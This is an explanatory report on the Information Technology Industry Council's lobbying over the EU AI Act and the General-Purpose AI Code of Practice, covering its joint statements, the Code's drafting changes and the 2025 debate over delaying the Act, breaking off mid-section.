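# The Information Technology Industry Council on the EU AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

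## What is ITI, and what did the AI Act require of the companies it represents?

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association of technology companies, with headquarters in Washington and an office in Brussels. It lobbies governments on trade, tax, data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Its lobbying in Europe includes work on the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU has applied it in stages since then.

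The Act affects ITI's members in two ways. First, it puts duties directly on companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, as some members do. These models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. Second, the Act sets requirements for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, whoever made the underlying model. ITI lobbied on both parts before and after the law passed, sometimes in its own name and often in joint statements with other associations. The joint statements include only what the signatories could agree on, so they don't show everything each of them wanted.

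### Members, staff and lobbying

ITI dates from 1916. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), a ranking of technology associations, lists Jason Oxman as ITI's chief executive and Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel among its members. Curi's *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026) adds OpenAI and Nvidia. ITI's members therefore include two of the leading developers of GPAI models, as well as chipmakers, device makers and cloud companies with different interests in the AI Act.

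Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a member until September 2026, when it left over American chip policy. ITI had asked Congress to strip three export-control bills from the annual defence bill, and Anthropic supported all three. An ITI spokesperson responded that opposition to the bills was the "broad consensus position of the ITI membership". Curi also reports that Anthropic had already disagreed with OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation. ITI's positions on the AI Act are likewise a consensus among competing companies, and may not reflect the view of any one of them.

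ITI opened its Brussels office in October 2017. Guido Lobrano, Senior Vice President and Director General for Europe, runs its work on EU policy, including AI. According to internetforum.eu's *Speaker profile*, Lobrano is a lawyer who joined ITI in 2017 from BusinessEurope, the confederation of European industry, where he had headed digital and internal market policy. In press coverage of the AI Act, ITI's spokesman is Marco Leto Barone, a policy director. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes him speaking for ITI in July 2025.

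Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their spending and staff in a public database, the EU Transparency Register. ITI first registered on 5 January 2015. LobbyFacts' *ITI*, a copy of the entry from 16 February 2024, lists declared spending of €600,000 to €699,999 for the year from December 2022 to November 2023. ITI declared twelve lobbyists, four full time and eight for a quarter of their time (six full-time equivalents). Five people, including Lobrano and Leto Barone, held passes to the European Parliament in early February 2025. The spending figure covers the last full year of negotiations over the Act, but not the drafting of the Code of Practice or the amendments of 2026, which came later.

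ITI's declared budget is small by Brussels standards. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, put the digital industry's lobbying spending at €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). ITI's budget is about 0.6% of the 2023 total. But its larger members also lobby on their own, so the association's budget is a poor guide to the resources behind a position its members share.

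The entry also records 61 meetings with the upper levels of the Commission since late 2014. That number is too high because LobbyFacts counts some meetings more than once. For example, a single conversation with the trade commissioner's team in Ireland in March 2020 appears four times. Judging by their declared subjects, nine separate meetings between October 2018 and January 2024 dealt at least partly with AI. In one of them, on 14 November 2023, ITI met the cabinet (the private office) of Vice-President Věra Jourová, 13 days before ITI and five other associations published their objections to the draft Act. Another meeting with the same cabinet, on 24 January 2024, had "AI" as its only subject. The list omits meetings with officials who rank below director-general and work outside a commissioner's cabinet, a group that includes most of those who handle the Act from day to day.

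Members of the Parliament also publish their meetings. MP of the Week's *Michael McNamara*, a third-party listing, shows that the Irish member discussed "EU digital policies" with ITI on 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission proposed to amend the Act. The same site's *Giorgio Gori* shows that the Italian member met ITI on 17 February 2026 about the Cybersecurity Act and the Digital Omnibus, the package that contained those amendments. Neither listing records what ITI asked for.

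### The duties of model developers

The Act separates models from systems. A model becomes an AI system, as the European Commission explains in its answers to frequent questions about the Act, only once somebody adds further components such as a user interface. Most of the Act concerns systems. Its fifth chapter concerns GPAI models, and Article 53 gives every provider of one (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) four main duties:

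- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on the model, enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the wishes of rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
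- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is a GPAI model with systemic risk. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, a model is presumed to qualify under Article 51 if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) in total. A provider whose model exceeds this threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

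The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it can also place a model in the upper tier even if the model falls below the threshold. In its answers, the Commission mentions the model's autonomy and use of tools as factors that can be decisive in that decision.

Article 55 adds to the Article 53 duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate these models using up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

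Article 56 leaves the question of how much testing is enough to codes of practice, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, must encourage and facilitate. This led to the Code of Practice of July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) calls it a voluntary tool, and the law firm Paul, Weiss's briefing *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* confirms that it creates no legally binding obligations. Companies benefit from signing because the Act allows providers to rely on such a code to demonstrate that they meet their transparency, copyright and systemic-risk duties, as Jones Day's *EU AI Act* (2025) explains.

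That gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard, a European technical standard that carries a presumption of conformity, meaning the regulator starts by assuming that the company complies with the law. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out that the Code carries no such presumption. A signatory can offer its adherence as evidence, but the AI Office can still find that evidence insufficient. However, no harmonised standard for GPAI models existed when the duties began to apply, and a company that did not sign the Code had to show compliance by some other adequate means. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Although signing was voluntary, large developers therefore had good reasons to care about the Code's wording.

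### The high-risk regime

The Act's rules on high-risk AI systems affect more of ITI's members. These systems fall into two groups. Annex I lists existing EU product laws, and AI can count as high-risk if it is a product covered by those laws, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, with specific uses under each. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives the examples of software that sorts job applications and systems that score people for credit.

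Before such a system goes on sale, the company offering it must have a risk management process, data quality controls, logging and provision for human oversight. It must also register the system in an EU database (for most Annex III uses) and give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use it. Harmonised standards matter a great deal here too, because they turn phrases like "human oversight" into criteria a company can check its system against. Systems outside these groups face few requirements. When the Commission drafted the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face none.

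### Timetable and fines

Lawmakers originally spread the obligations over three years, but the Digital Omnibus later changed some of the dates for high-risk systems.

| Date | What was to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; no obligations apply yet |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, definitions and the duty to promote AI literacy apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of GPAI providers apply to new models |
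| 2 August 2026 | The Annex III high-risk rules and the transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes apply; the AI Office can enforce the GPAI rules |
| 2 August 2027 | The Annex I high-risk rules apply; GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, reports that the rules for GPAI providers applied from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. A company that released a model in September 2025 therefore had to comply from the first day but could not be fined for a breach until August 2026.

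After that the Commission can fine a GPAI provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine is €3 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with less than €500 million in turnover, so the 3% limit applies to ITI's largest members.

### The joint statement of November 2023

ITI had opposed much of this design. While the Parliament was working on its version of the Act, ITI signed at least one broad industry appeal, Bulgarian Industrial Association's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*. The signatories, which ranged from carmakers to insurers, urged the Parliament to take the time it needed. A more specific text followed on 27 November 2023, in the last weeks of the closed negotiations between the Parliament, the member states and the Commission. ITI signed it with BSA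 | The Software Alliance, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe and eco, a German internet industry association. The full text is in DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023).

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for GPAI models. The member states added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022, and the Parliament added rules for "foundation models", a near-synonym for GPAI models, to its own in June 2023. The six associations objected on principle, arguing that the Act was meant to be neutral about technology and to regulate AI according to the risk of each use. On this view, a rule that applies to a type of model regardless of its use conflicts with that approach, because the same model can draft a birthday message or screen job applicants, and only the second use calls for safeguards.

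The associations also objected to the drafts singling out some models as "highly capable" or as having "high impact", because they saw no clear link between those criteria and the risk of whatever a company might build on the model. They added that any technical measure of capability should rest on scientific consensus and on consultation with industry, academics and civil society. They opposed new copyright requirements because EU law already let rightsholders opt out of text and data mining, under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, and nobody had assessed the impact of going further.

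Negotiators reached a deal 12 days later and kept all three things the associations had objected to. The Act gave GPAI models their own chapter. It made "high-impact capabilities" the test for the upper tier, with a threshold based on computation regardless of how a model is used. Article 53 requires both the copyright policy and the public summary of training content.

The associations lost only in part on the second and third points. A provider can contest its classification, the Commission can revise the threshold, and a scientific panel advises on which models belong in the upper tier. The copyright policy is based on the same opt-out that the associations had called sufficient, so the training summary is more clearly a new requirement.

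The lawmakers gave their reasons in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. The first is that many products may be built on a single model, and the companies that make those products cannot meet their own obligations unless they understand the model, which only its developer can explain. The second is systemic risk, which includes help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and loss of human control over a model. The lawmakers wrote that such risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

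This second reason is the better answer to the associations. If the danger lies in what a model can do for anyone who obtains it, a law that applies only to declared uses will not cover that danger, because no one will declare a cyberattack as the intended use. The reason is weaker as a defense of the threshold. Training computation is easy to count and tends to rise with capability, but it is still a proxy, and the associations were right that it does not measure risk.

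They got something close to one of their requests, a formal mechanism for model developers to share information about "model capabilities and limitations" with deployers. Article 53 obliges developers to give downstream providers that kind of information. The statement probably doesn't deserve credit for this, since the Parliament's position of June 2023 already contained a similar duty. The request is consistent with ITI's own AI Accountability Framework, which, as Burgan reports for MeriTalk, includes sharing information along the value chain and testing frontier models before release among its seven baseline practices. ITI presented these as practices that companies should follow and already were following, whereas the Act made comparable practices compulsory for some of the same companies.

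The associations had also asked for a "co-regulatory" process in which companies and outside experts could help shape the obligations on models. Article 56 came close to providing one. It allowed the AI Office to invite model providers to help draw up the codes of practice, with support from downstream companies, academics and civil society groups. Much of what Articles 53 and 55 would require in practice was still undecided when the Act became law.

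## What did ITI ask for in the Code of Practice, and what did the final text contain?

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code, partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. They led four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it within companies. According to the European Commission, more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups. Trade associations such as ITI could comment on the text.

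### The drafting, from September 2024 to July 2025

ITI's first recorded step was to ask for more time. The Commission opened a public consultation on 30 July 2024 and gave respondents until 10 September. On 8 August ITI and ten other associations requested at least two more weeks in a joint letter, published as CCIA Europe's *Joint Industry Request To Extend Deadline For Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024). They said that the six weeks fell in the summer recess and that associations have to collect their members' views before replying. Homo Digitalis (2024), a Greek digital rights group, gives the final deadline as 18 September, so the associations got eight extra days.

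There is no known submission in ITI's own name, either from this consultation or from the later rounds of comment. It is also unclear whether ITI joined the plenary, the large group of participants who could comment on each draft. ITI members that develop models had another way to give input, through workshops the organisers held for model providers, including one on 23 October 2024 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2025). The chairs used these workshops alongside the written comments.

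The experts published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second in December. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out in March. Stieffatre, in *Future General Purpose AI Code of Practice should not become an additional*, attributes the delay partly to doubts about whether some companies would sign. According to the chairs' opening statement in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the consultation had drawn 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts drew 354 and 336 responses.

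Participants had until 30 March to comment on the third draft, the last one made public before the final text. The Act required a finished Code by 2 May, but the Commission published it on 10 July, about three weeks before GPAI providers' duties began to apply.

### The joint statement of May 2025

ITI's clearest requests come from a one-page text that it signed with nine other associations after the May deadline had slipped, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. The signatories included BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and the Danish and Swedish business confederations. They accepted that a code could be useful, since it would give companies legal certainty in an area with few technical standards. But they found the third draft too complex and burdensome, and in places beyond the scope of the Act. They gave four examples:

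- the "mandatory" use of outsiders to assess risks;
- complicated rules on what companies had to notify and report;
- copyright commitments that went further than the Act;
- uncertainty about what the Code would mean for downstream providers.

The associations asked for a much simpler and less prescriptive final text, and warned that companies might otherwise decline to sign. They also wanted enough time to comply. They did not say which measures they meant or propose other wording, so matching each complaint to a passage in the draft takes some inference.

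### Third parties in risk assessment

interface, a European think tank, called mandatory third-party assessment before release arguably the most contentious measure of the whole process. The Act itself leaves the question open. Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing, without saying who must do the work. Recital 114 allows for internal testing or independent external testing, as appropriate.

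The experts' first draft went further and would have required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* noted that the Act did not yet provide for such external audits.

By the third draft, the duty had acquired a start date and several exceptions. From 2 November 2025, a signatory would need independent external assessors to examine every systemic risk it had identified in a model before putting the model on the market. It could skip this step if the model was "safely derived" from another safe model, or at least as safe as one already on the market. That comparison had strict conditions:

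- The older model had to have gone through the Code's risk process, or to have been on the market before 2 May 2025.
- It could have no known material safety flaws, and the signatory had to know enough about its design and safeguards to make the comparison.
- The new model had to score no higher on tests of dangerous capabilities, and could not have any additional capabilities or create new risk scenarios.

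A company would therefore probably not have needed an assessor to release a smaller, weaker version of its flagship model, but it would have needed one to release a new flagship with better hacking skills.

A signatory could also proceed without an assessment if it could not find a qualified assessor after a real effort, such as a public call lasting at least two weeks. It then had to treat the missing assessment as a source of extra risk when deciding whether the model was safe enough to release. "Mandatory" was thus a fair description of the rule for the most capable new models, but the rule had substantial exceptions.

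The final Code kept the duty to use external evaluators. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix as requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or reasonable efforts to find evaluators fail. Evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Signatories give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. A signatory that uses no external evaluator must justify this in its Model Report, the safety document it sends to the AI Office.

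The main concession narrowed the role of outside evaluators. The third draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". Under the final safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), outsiders carry out model evaluations, meaning tests of what the model can and tends to do, while the company estimates the risk and decides whether it is acceptable. This partly addresses the associations' complaint about third parties in "risk assessments", but the final text keeps outside testing of the model, which was the most intrusive part of the duty.

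The third draft required a research programme that gave outside assessors free access to models after release. The final text still requires free access and extends it to the model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), but exempts models that count as similarly safe.

The associations had a reasonable legal case, because the Act permits internal testing and the Code made external testing the norm. Their case on the merits is weaker. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result, and interface argued that outside assessment protects the public and could also help European AI innovation. Companies had objected that there were too few competent evaluators, and the experts had responded in the third draft by delaying the start date and letting companies refuse an assessor who would not protect trade secrets.

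### Notification and reporting

The Act already requires providers to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk and to report serious incidents. Under Article 56, signatories of a code are also expected to report regularly on how they implement it. The associations' complaint could therefore only concern the amount and complexity of the reporting.

The Safety and Security part shrank from sixteen commitments to ten, although some of this was merging. The text of the chapter in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* shows that several duties became lighter and others heavier:

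| Duty | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Same deadlines |
| Event that triggers the 10-day deadline | Grave harm to a person's physical integrity | A person's death |
| Incident records | Keep for 36 months | Keep for five years |
| Assessment of safety plans for each new model | Send to the AI Office during development | No separate assessment |
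| First Model Report | Send by the time of release | Up to 15 business days later if the AI Office sees good faith and gets an interim report |
| Model Report updates | After a material change | After a material change, and at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
| Other safety documentation | Keep until 12 months after the model's retirement | Keep for ten years after release |

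The separate assessment was probably the most burdensome requirement removed. It would have required a company to describe its forecasts, planned tests and expected risks within four weeks of notifying the AI Office of a model, and sometimes to update that description before release. In the third draft, the chairs acknowledged that many providers saw this part of the Code as paperwork with too little benefit, and promised to streamline it further.

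However, the final Code brought back the six-monthly update, a duty that some readers had found in the second draft and the experts had removed from the third. A company can skip an update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one will replace it within a month. Overall, the associations got fewer separate procedures, but not clearly less reporting.

### Copyright

The third draft set out six measures for the copyright policy that Article 53 requires. Signatories would follow robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a website not to visit. They would not bypass paywalls, and would make reasonable efforts to keep their crawlers off piracy sites.

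Three other measures are more likely targets of the complaint, because Article 53 does not mention what they cover. Under the first, developers were to find out whether third-party datasets had been collected in line with robots.txt. The second required reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising protected works to the point of repeatedly reproducing them. The third required a complaints channel for rightsholders. Whether these measures exceeded the Act depends on how broadly one reads "a policy to comply with Union law". A model that reproduces a novel may infringe copyright even if the developer respected every opt-out, so the measure on memorisation is easier to defend than the one on third-party datasets.

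The final Copyright chapter has five measures. It drops the duty to check third-party datasets, but keeps the other two duties the associations had criticised and makes them somewhat firmer. Signatories must put in place technical safeguards against infringing outputs. They must also deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, whereas the draft had required only a channel for submitting them. Andrews reports that Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe said the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

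### Downstream companies and the Commission's guidelines

Companies that build on somebody else's model had reason for concern because they need information from the developer and might count as model providers themselves if they adapt the model. The associations did not say which concern they had in mind.

The third draft required signatories to pass documentation to downstream providers in a timely manner. The final Transparency chapter gives signatories up to 14 days to answer a request for further information, barring exceptional circumstances. The drafters also removed a duty that could have affected downstream companies directly. The third draft would have required developers to use their best efforts to get information about a model's use from licensees and downstream providers when other monitoring was insufficient. The final safety chapter mentions this cooperation in its recitals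 but not as a specific duty.

Civil society groups, by contrast, worried that the Code would require too little openness. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, warned that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected, among other things, that developers would have to publish little more than contact details.

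The Code could not settle the obligations of companies that modify a model, because those depend on who counts as a provider under the Act. In the third draft, the chairs had said that obligations should fall on modifiers only in clearly specified cases and should cover only the modification. They left the details to the AI Office. In ITI's statement on the final Code, Marco Leto Barone also addressed this open question, Andrews reports, calling "clear and well-scoped Commission guidelines" essential to understanding what the measures covered and asking for enough time to comply.

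The Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025. Under their indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^24 operations, for example, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10^24 before the duties applied. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a limited amount of extra training, normally takes far less. A company that exceeds that threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the model carries systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties also apply.

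This gave most downstream companies a clear and favourable answer. But the rule can miss dangerous modifications, because a small amount of fine-tuning, well below the threshold, can remove a model's safeguards. The industry associations had criticised computation as a poor measure of risk in 2023, when the Act used it to place models in the upper tier, although the same measure now keeps most of their downstream members out of scope.

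### Reactions to the final Code

ITI neither endorsed nor rejected the Code on 10 July. Leto Barone said companies would have to decide whether it was workable, and that ITI would watch how the Commission and member states judged its fit with the Act. Some of ITI's members signed within weeks and others did not, so a neutral position avoided committing any of them.

Two other signatories of the May statement took clearer positions on the same day. CCIA Europe said that the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", although de Champris acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures. BSA welcomed the Code with reservations. The three associations had agreed on the problems with the third draft but disagreed about how far the final text fixed them.

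Some members of the European Parliament thought the drafters had conceded too much. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act, wrote to the Commission with Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak. Andrews reports that they objected to the last-minute removal of public transparency elements and to weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. They also complained that Parliament had not been consulted on these changes, while "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft". If that is right, ITI's largest members may have seen the Code before the legislators did, although the letter does not name the companies.

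The texts partly support the complaint about substance. Under the third draft, companies could meet the transparency duty by publishing their safety frameworks and either their Model Reports or summaries of them. The final Code requires only summaries, and only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Models that count as similarly safe are exempt. The third draft also set a minimum level of protection against model theft, SL3 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. Under the final Code, each company defines its own security goal, though the goal must cover certain kinds of attacker. Some other provisions, such as the six-monthly updates, became stricter. The published versions do not show which changes came at the last minute, because the work done in the four months between them was not published.

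Benifei nonetheless said that negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He thought model providers had no excuse for failing to uphold the Code because of the concessions they had received.

### Which members signed

On 1 August 2025, the day before the GPAI duties began to apply, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. ITI had reserved judgement on this question.

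The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 organisations that signed all three chapters. They include Amazon, Google and OpenAI, all ITI members, and Anthropic, which left ITI in 2026. Microsoft and IBM signed too. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) names Apple and Nvidia as ITI members. Neither is on the list, but that does not show that either company refused to sign.

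Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The associations had raised both objections in May. Neither company appears in press lists of ITI's members, though those lists are incomplete.

The associations had warned that companies might not sign the Code if the text did not change. Most of the leading Western developers signed the final version, which still contained external evaluation, detailed incident reports and a copyright complaints procedure. The developers may have found the changes sufficient, or they may have preferred a burdensome Code to proving compliance without one.

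## Did ITI call for the AI Act to be delayed?

ITI did not ask the EU to delay the AI Act in any known statement from 2025. It asked for time to comply, in a May statement with nine other associations and on its own in July. Other business groups, including some that had signed the May statement, openly called for a pause.

### ITI's requests for time

In the joint statement of May 2025, published by EuroISPA, the signatories asked the Commission to "ensure the implementation timelines allow companies sufficient time to comply". They did not specify which timelines they meant or how much time would be enough. The request could be read as a hint that the GPAI rules should start later than 2 August 2025, but the signatories did not ask for that, and they did not mention the high-risk rules.

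ITI's own statement of 10 July was more specific. Andrews quotes Marco Leto Barone as saying that the Commission's guidelines "must also grant sufficient time for implementation and compliance", since the rules for models were about to apply. Guidelines explain how the Commission interprets a law but cannot change a date written into it, so ITI was asking for something closer to a grace period than a delay. On the same day, Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe went further, saying that "more time is needed to finalise the overall framework".

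On 10 April 2025, Poland, which then chaired the Council of the EU, the body of member state governments, held a roundtable with industry on simplifying the EU's digital laws. *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (Council of the EU, 2025) lists ITI among the 13 associations that attended. One idea in the report was to "stop the clock" on technology laws when compliance tools such as standards are not available, as the EU had just done with its sustainability rules. The report does not link this idea to any particular association, and Poland also consulted outside the roundtable, so its inclusion is not evidence of ITI's position.

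ITI had another chance to ask for a delay that autumn. On 16 September the European Commission invited evidence on how to simplify its digital laws (*Commission collects feedback to simplify rules on data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence*, 2025). No reply from ITI is known, though it may have sent one.

ITI supported later dates after the Commission proposed them. In April 2026, ITI and 14 other associations signed a joint statement accepting the new timetable for certain rules, according to Agence Europe's *Europe's digital industry still hopes to influence negotiations*.

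### Who asked for what

The debate over "stopping the clock" involved four different requests:

- a pause of the whole Act, postponing every duty that did not yet apply;
- a delay of the high-risk rules until harmonised standards were ready;
- a delay of the GPAI rules due in August 2025;
- a grace period, in which the rules would apply on time but companies would have longer to comply in full.

The main participants asked for different combinations of these:

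| Who | When (2025) | Request | High-risk rules | GPAI rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 6 June | Consider postponing rules that lack compliance tools | If tools are missing | If tools are missing |
| Czech Republic | 6 June | Postpone everything not yet in application by two years | Delay | Delay |
| US Chamber of Commerce | 6 June | Delay the Act, with no length given | Delay | Delay |
| CCIA Europe | 26 June | Postpone the Act until all missing elements are in place | Delay | Delay |
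| Chief executives of 44 companies | 3 July | Stop the clock for two years | Delay | Delay |
| ITI | 10 July | Guidelines that allow time to comply | No request | Time to comply |
| Mario Draghi | 16 September | Pause the high-risk stage | Delay | No request |

Poland's position was more cautious than some of its supporters suggested. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, said Poland would "formally propose" a delay at the ministers' meeting on 6 June, but the Polish report only offered stakeholders' ideas "for further analysis". According to PYMNTS, Dariusz Standerski, the Polish junior minister who chaired the meeting, said a delay "could be reasonable" while the specifics remained unknown.

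At the same meeting, Czech deputy minister Jan Kavalírek asked for the two-year postponement. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that Spain's minister supported simpler rules but not deregulation, and quotes the minister as saying "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks."

The US Chamber also objected to what the Act required, and a delay alone would not have resolved those objections. Helzer and Torres called the Act's definitions vague and complained that it placed the heaviest burdens on developers of general-purpose AI, most of them American.

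On 5 June, CCIA Europe told the Commission that the August deadline left too little time for the GPAI rules. Three weeks later, as EU leaders met in Brussels, CCIA Europe called for a "bold 'stop-the-clock' intervention" covering the whole Act for as long as the necessary standards were unavailable or delayed. Its members include Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Apple and Google also belong to ITI, which did not demand a pause.

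The chief executives' letter came mainly from European industry. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) lists Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and the French AI developer Mistral among the signatories' companies. The signatories wanted the pause to cover both the GPAI and the high-risk rules, according to Kroet's *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*. Pinsent Masons quotes the letter as seeking the two years for "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules".

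Some groups made more limited requests. The European trade association DIGITALEUROPE recommended applying requirements only when harmonised standards were available, in its *Digital simplification package* (2025). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked for 24 more months for the high-risk rules in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, but only a grace period for the Code of Practice. Kroet and Genovese's *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* reports that Google and several other companies also sought a grace period for the Code. This request is the closest match to ITI's in July.

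### Were the rules ready?

Supporters of a delay argued that companies could not comply with the law because standards were missing, the Code was overdue and member states had been slow to appoint national authorities. These problems affected the two sets of rules differently.

For GPAI models, the strongest complaint was that the Code and the guidelines came out in July 2025, only weeks before the duties began to apply. A company that adapted other developers' models therefore had little time to learn whether the duties covered it.

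Large developers had a weaker case for delay. They had seen drafts of the Code since November 2024, and the Act already gave them something like the grace period ITI wanted. Models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. New models had to comply from the start, but the AI Office could not issue fines over them until August 2026. The shortage of national authorities mattered little to them, because the AI Office supervises GPAI models. Caroli argued in *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, published a few hours before the Code, that the compliance tools were ready and that the rules reflected what many companies already did.

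The case for delaying the high-risk rules was much stronger. The harmonised standards were missing, and nothing like the Code existed to fill the gap. In mid-2025, *A view from Brussels*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, estimated that companies would have at best one year to learn what compliance required and put it into practice. By October, the European AI Forum was saying in a position paper that the standards were unlikely to be fully available (EAIF, 2025).

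The Commission was also late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, it published a draft on 19 May 2026, only 75 days before the Annex III rules were originally due to start. Another problem was that in September 2025 it was still unclear in most member states who would supervise companies.

Helzer and Torres cite an EU estimate that a small firm developing high-risk AI could face €300,000 to €400,000 in initial costs, plus €29,277 a year for each system. A firm that paid for compliance work before the standards were ready might have to redo some of it. That is a good reason to link the high-risk rules to the standards, but it does not justify pausing the rest of the Act.

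### The case against delay

More than 50 civil society organisations signed 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July 2025, which opposed any delay. The signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reports that they addressed the letter to three commissioners, including Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology.

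The organisations argued that delaying or reopening the Act would undermine important accountability mechanisms. In their view, simplification "should not be used to drive deregulation", especially without credible evidence that this was necessary or would work. They wanted any simplification to build on existing legal protections.

Their suspicion that a delay would lead to weaker rules was reasonable, since the chief executives had named further simplification as one purpose of the pause. Their point about evidence is persuasive for the GPAI rules but less so for the high-risk rules, where the missing standards were themselves evidence of a problem. However, a delay also disadvantages the people the Act is supposed to protect. Until the high-risk rules apply, someone rejected by a hiring system does not benefit from the Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.

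Caroli argued that further delay would penalise companies that had prepared in good faith. IAPP reports that the Irish MEP Michael McNamara considered a delay acceptable but feared that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, told Andrews that his office had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But he thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans as soon as it met opposition.

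Some critics who think the Act is too strict also object to delaying it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) assesses the delay that the EU eventually adopted and argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly bought time. A delay does little for companies that object to the requirements themselves if the same requirements apply later.

### Why the Commission changed its position

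The Commission's early statements about a delay were mixed. At the ministers' meeting in June 2025, Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". But on 4 July, the day after the chief executives' letter, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and no pause.

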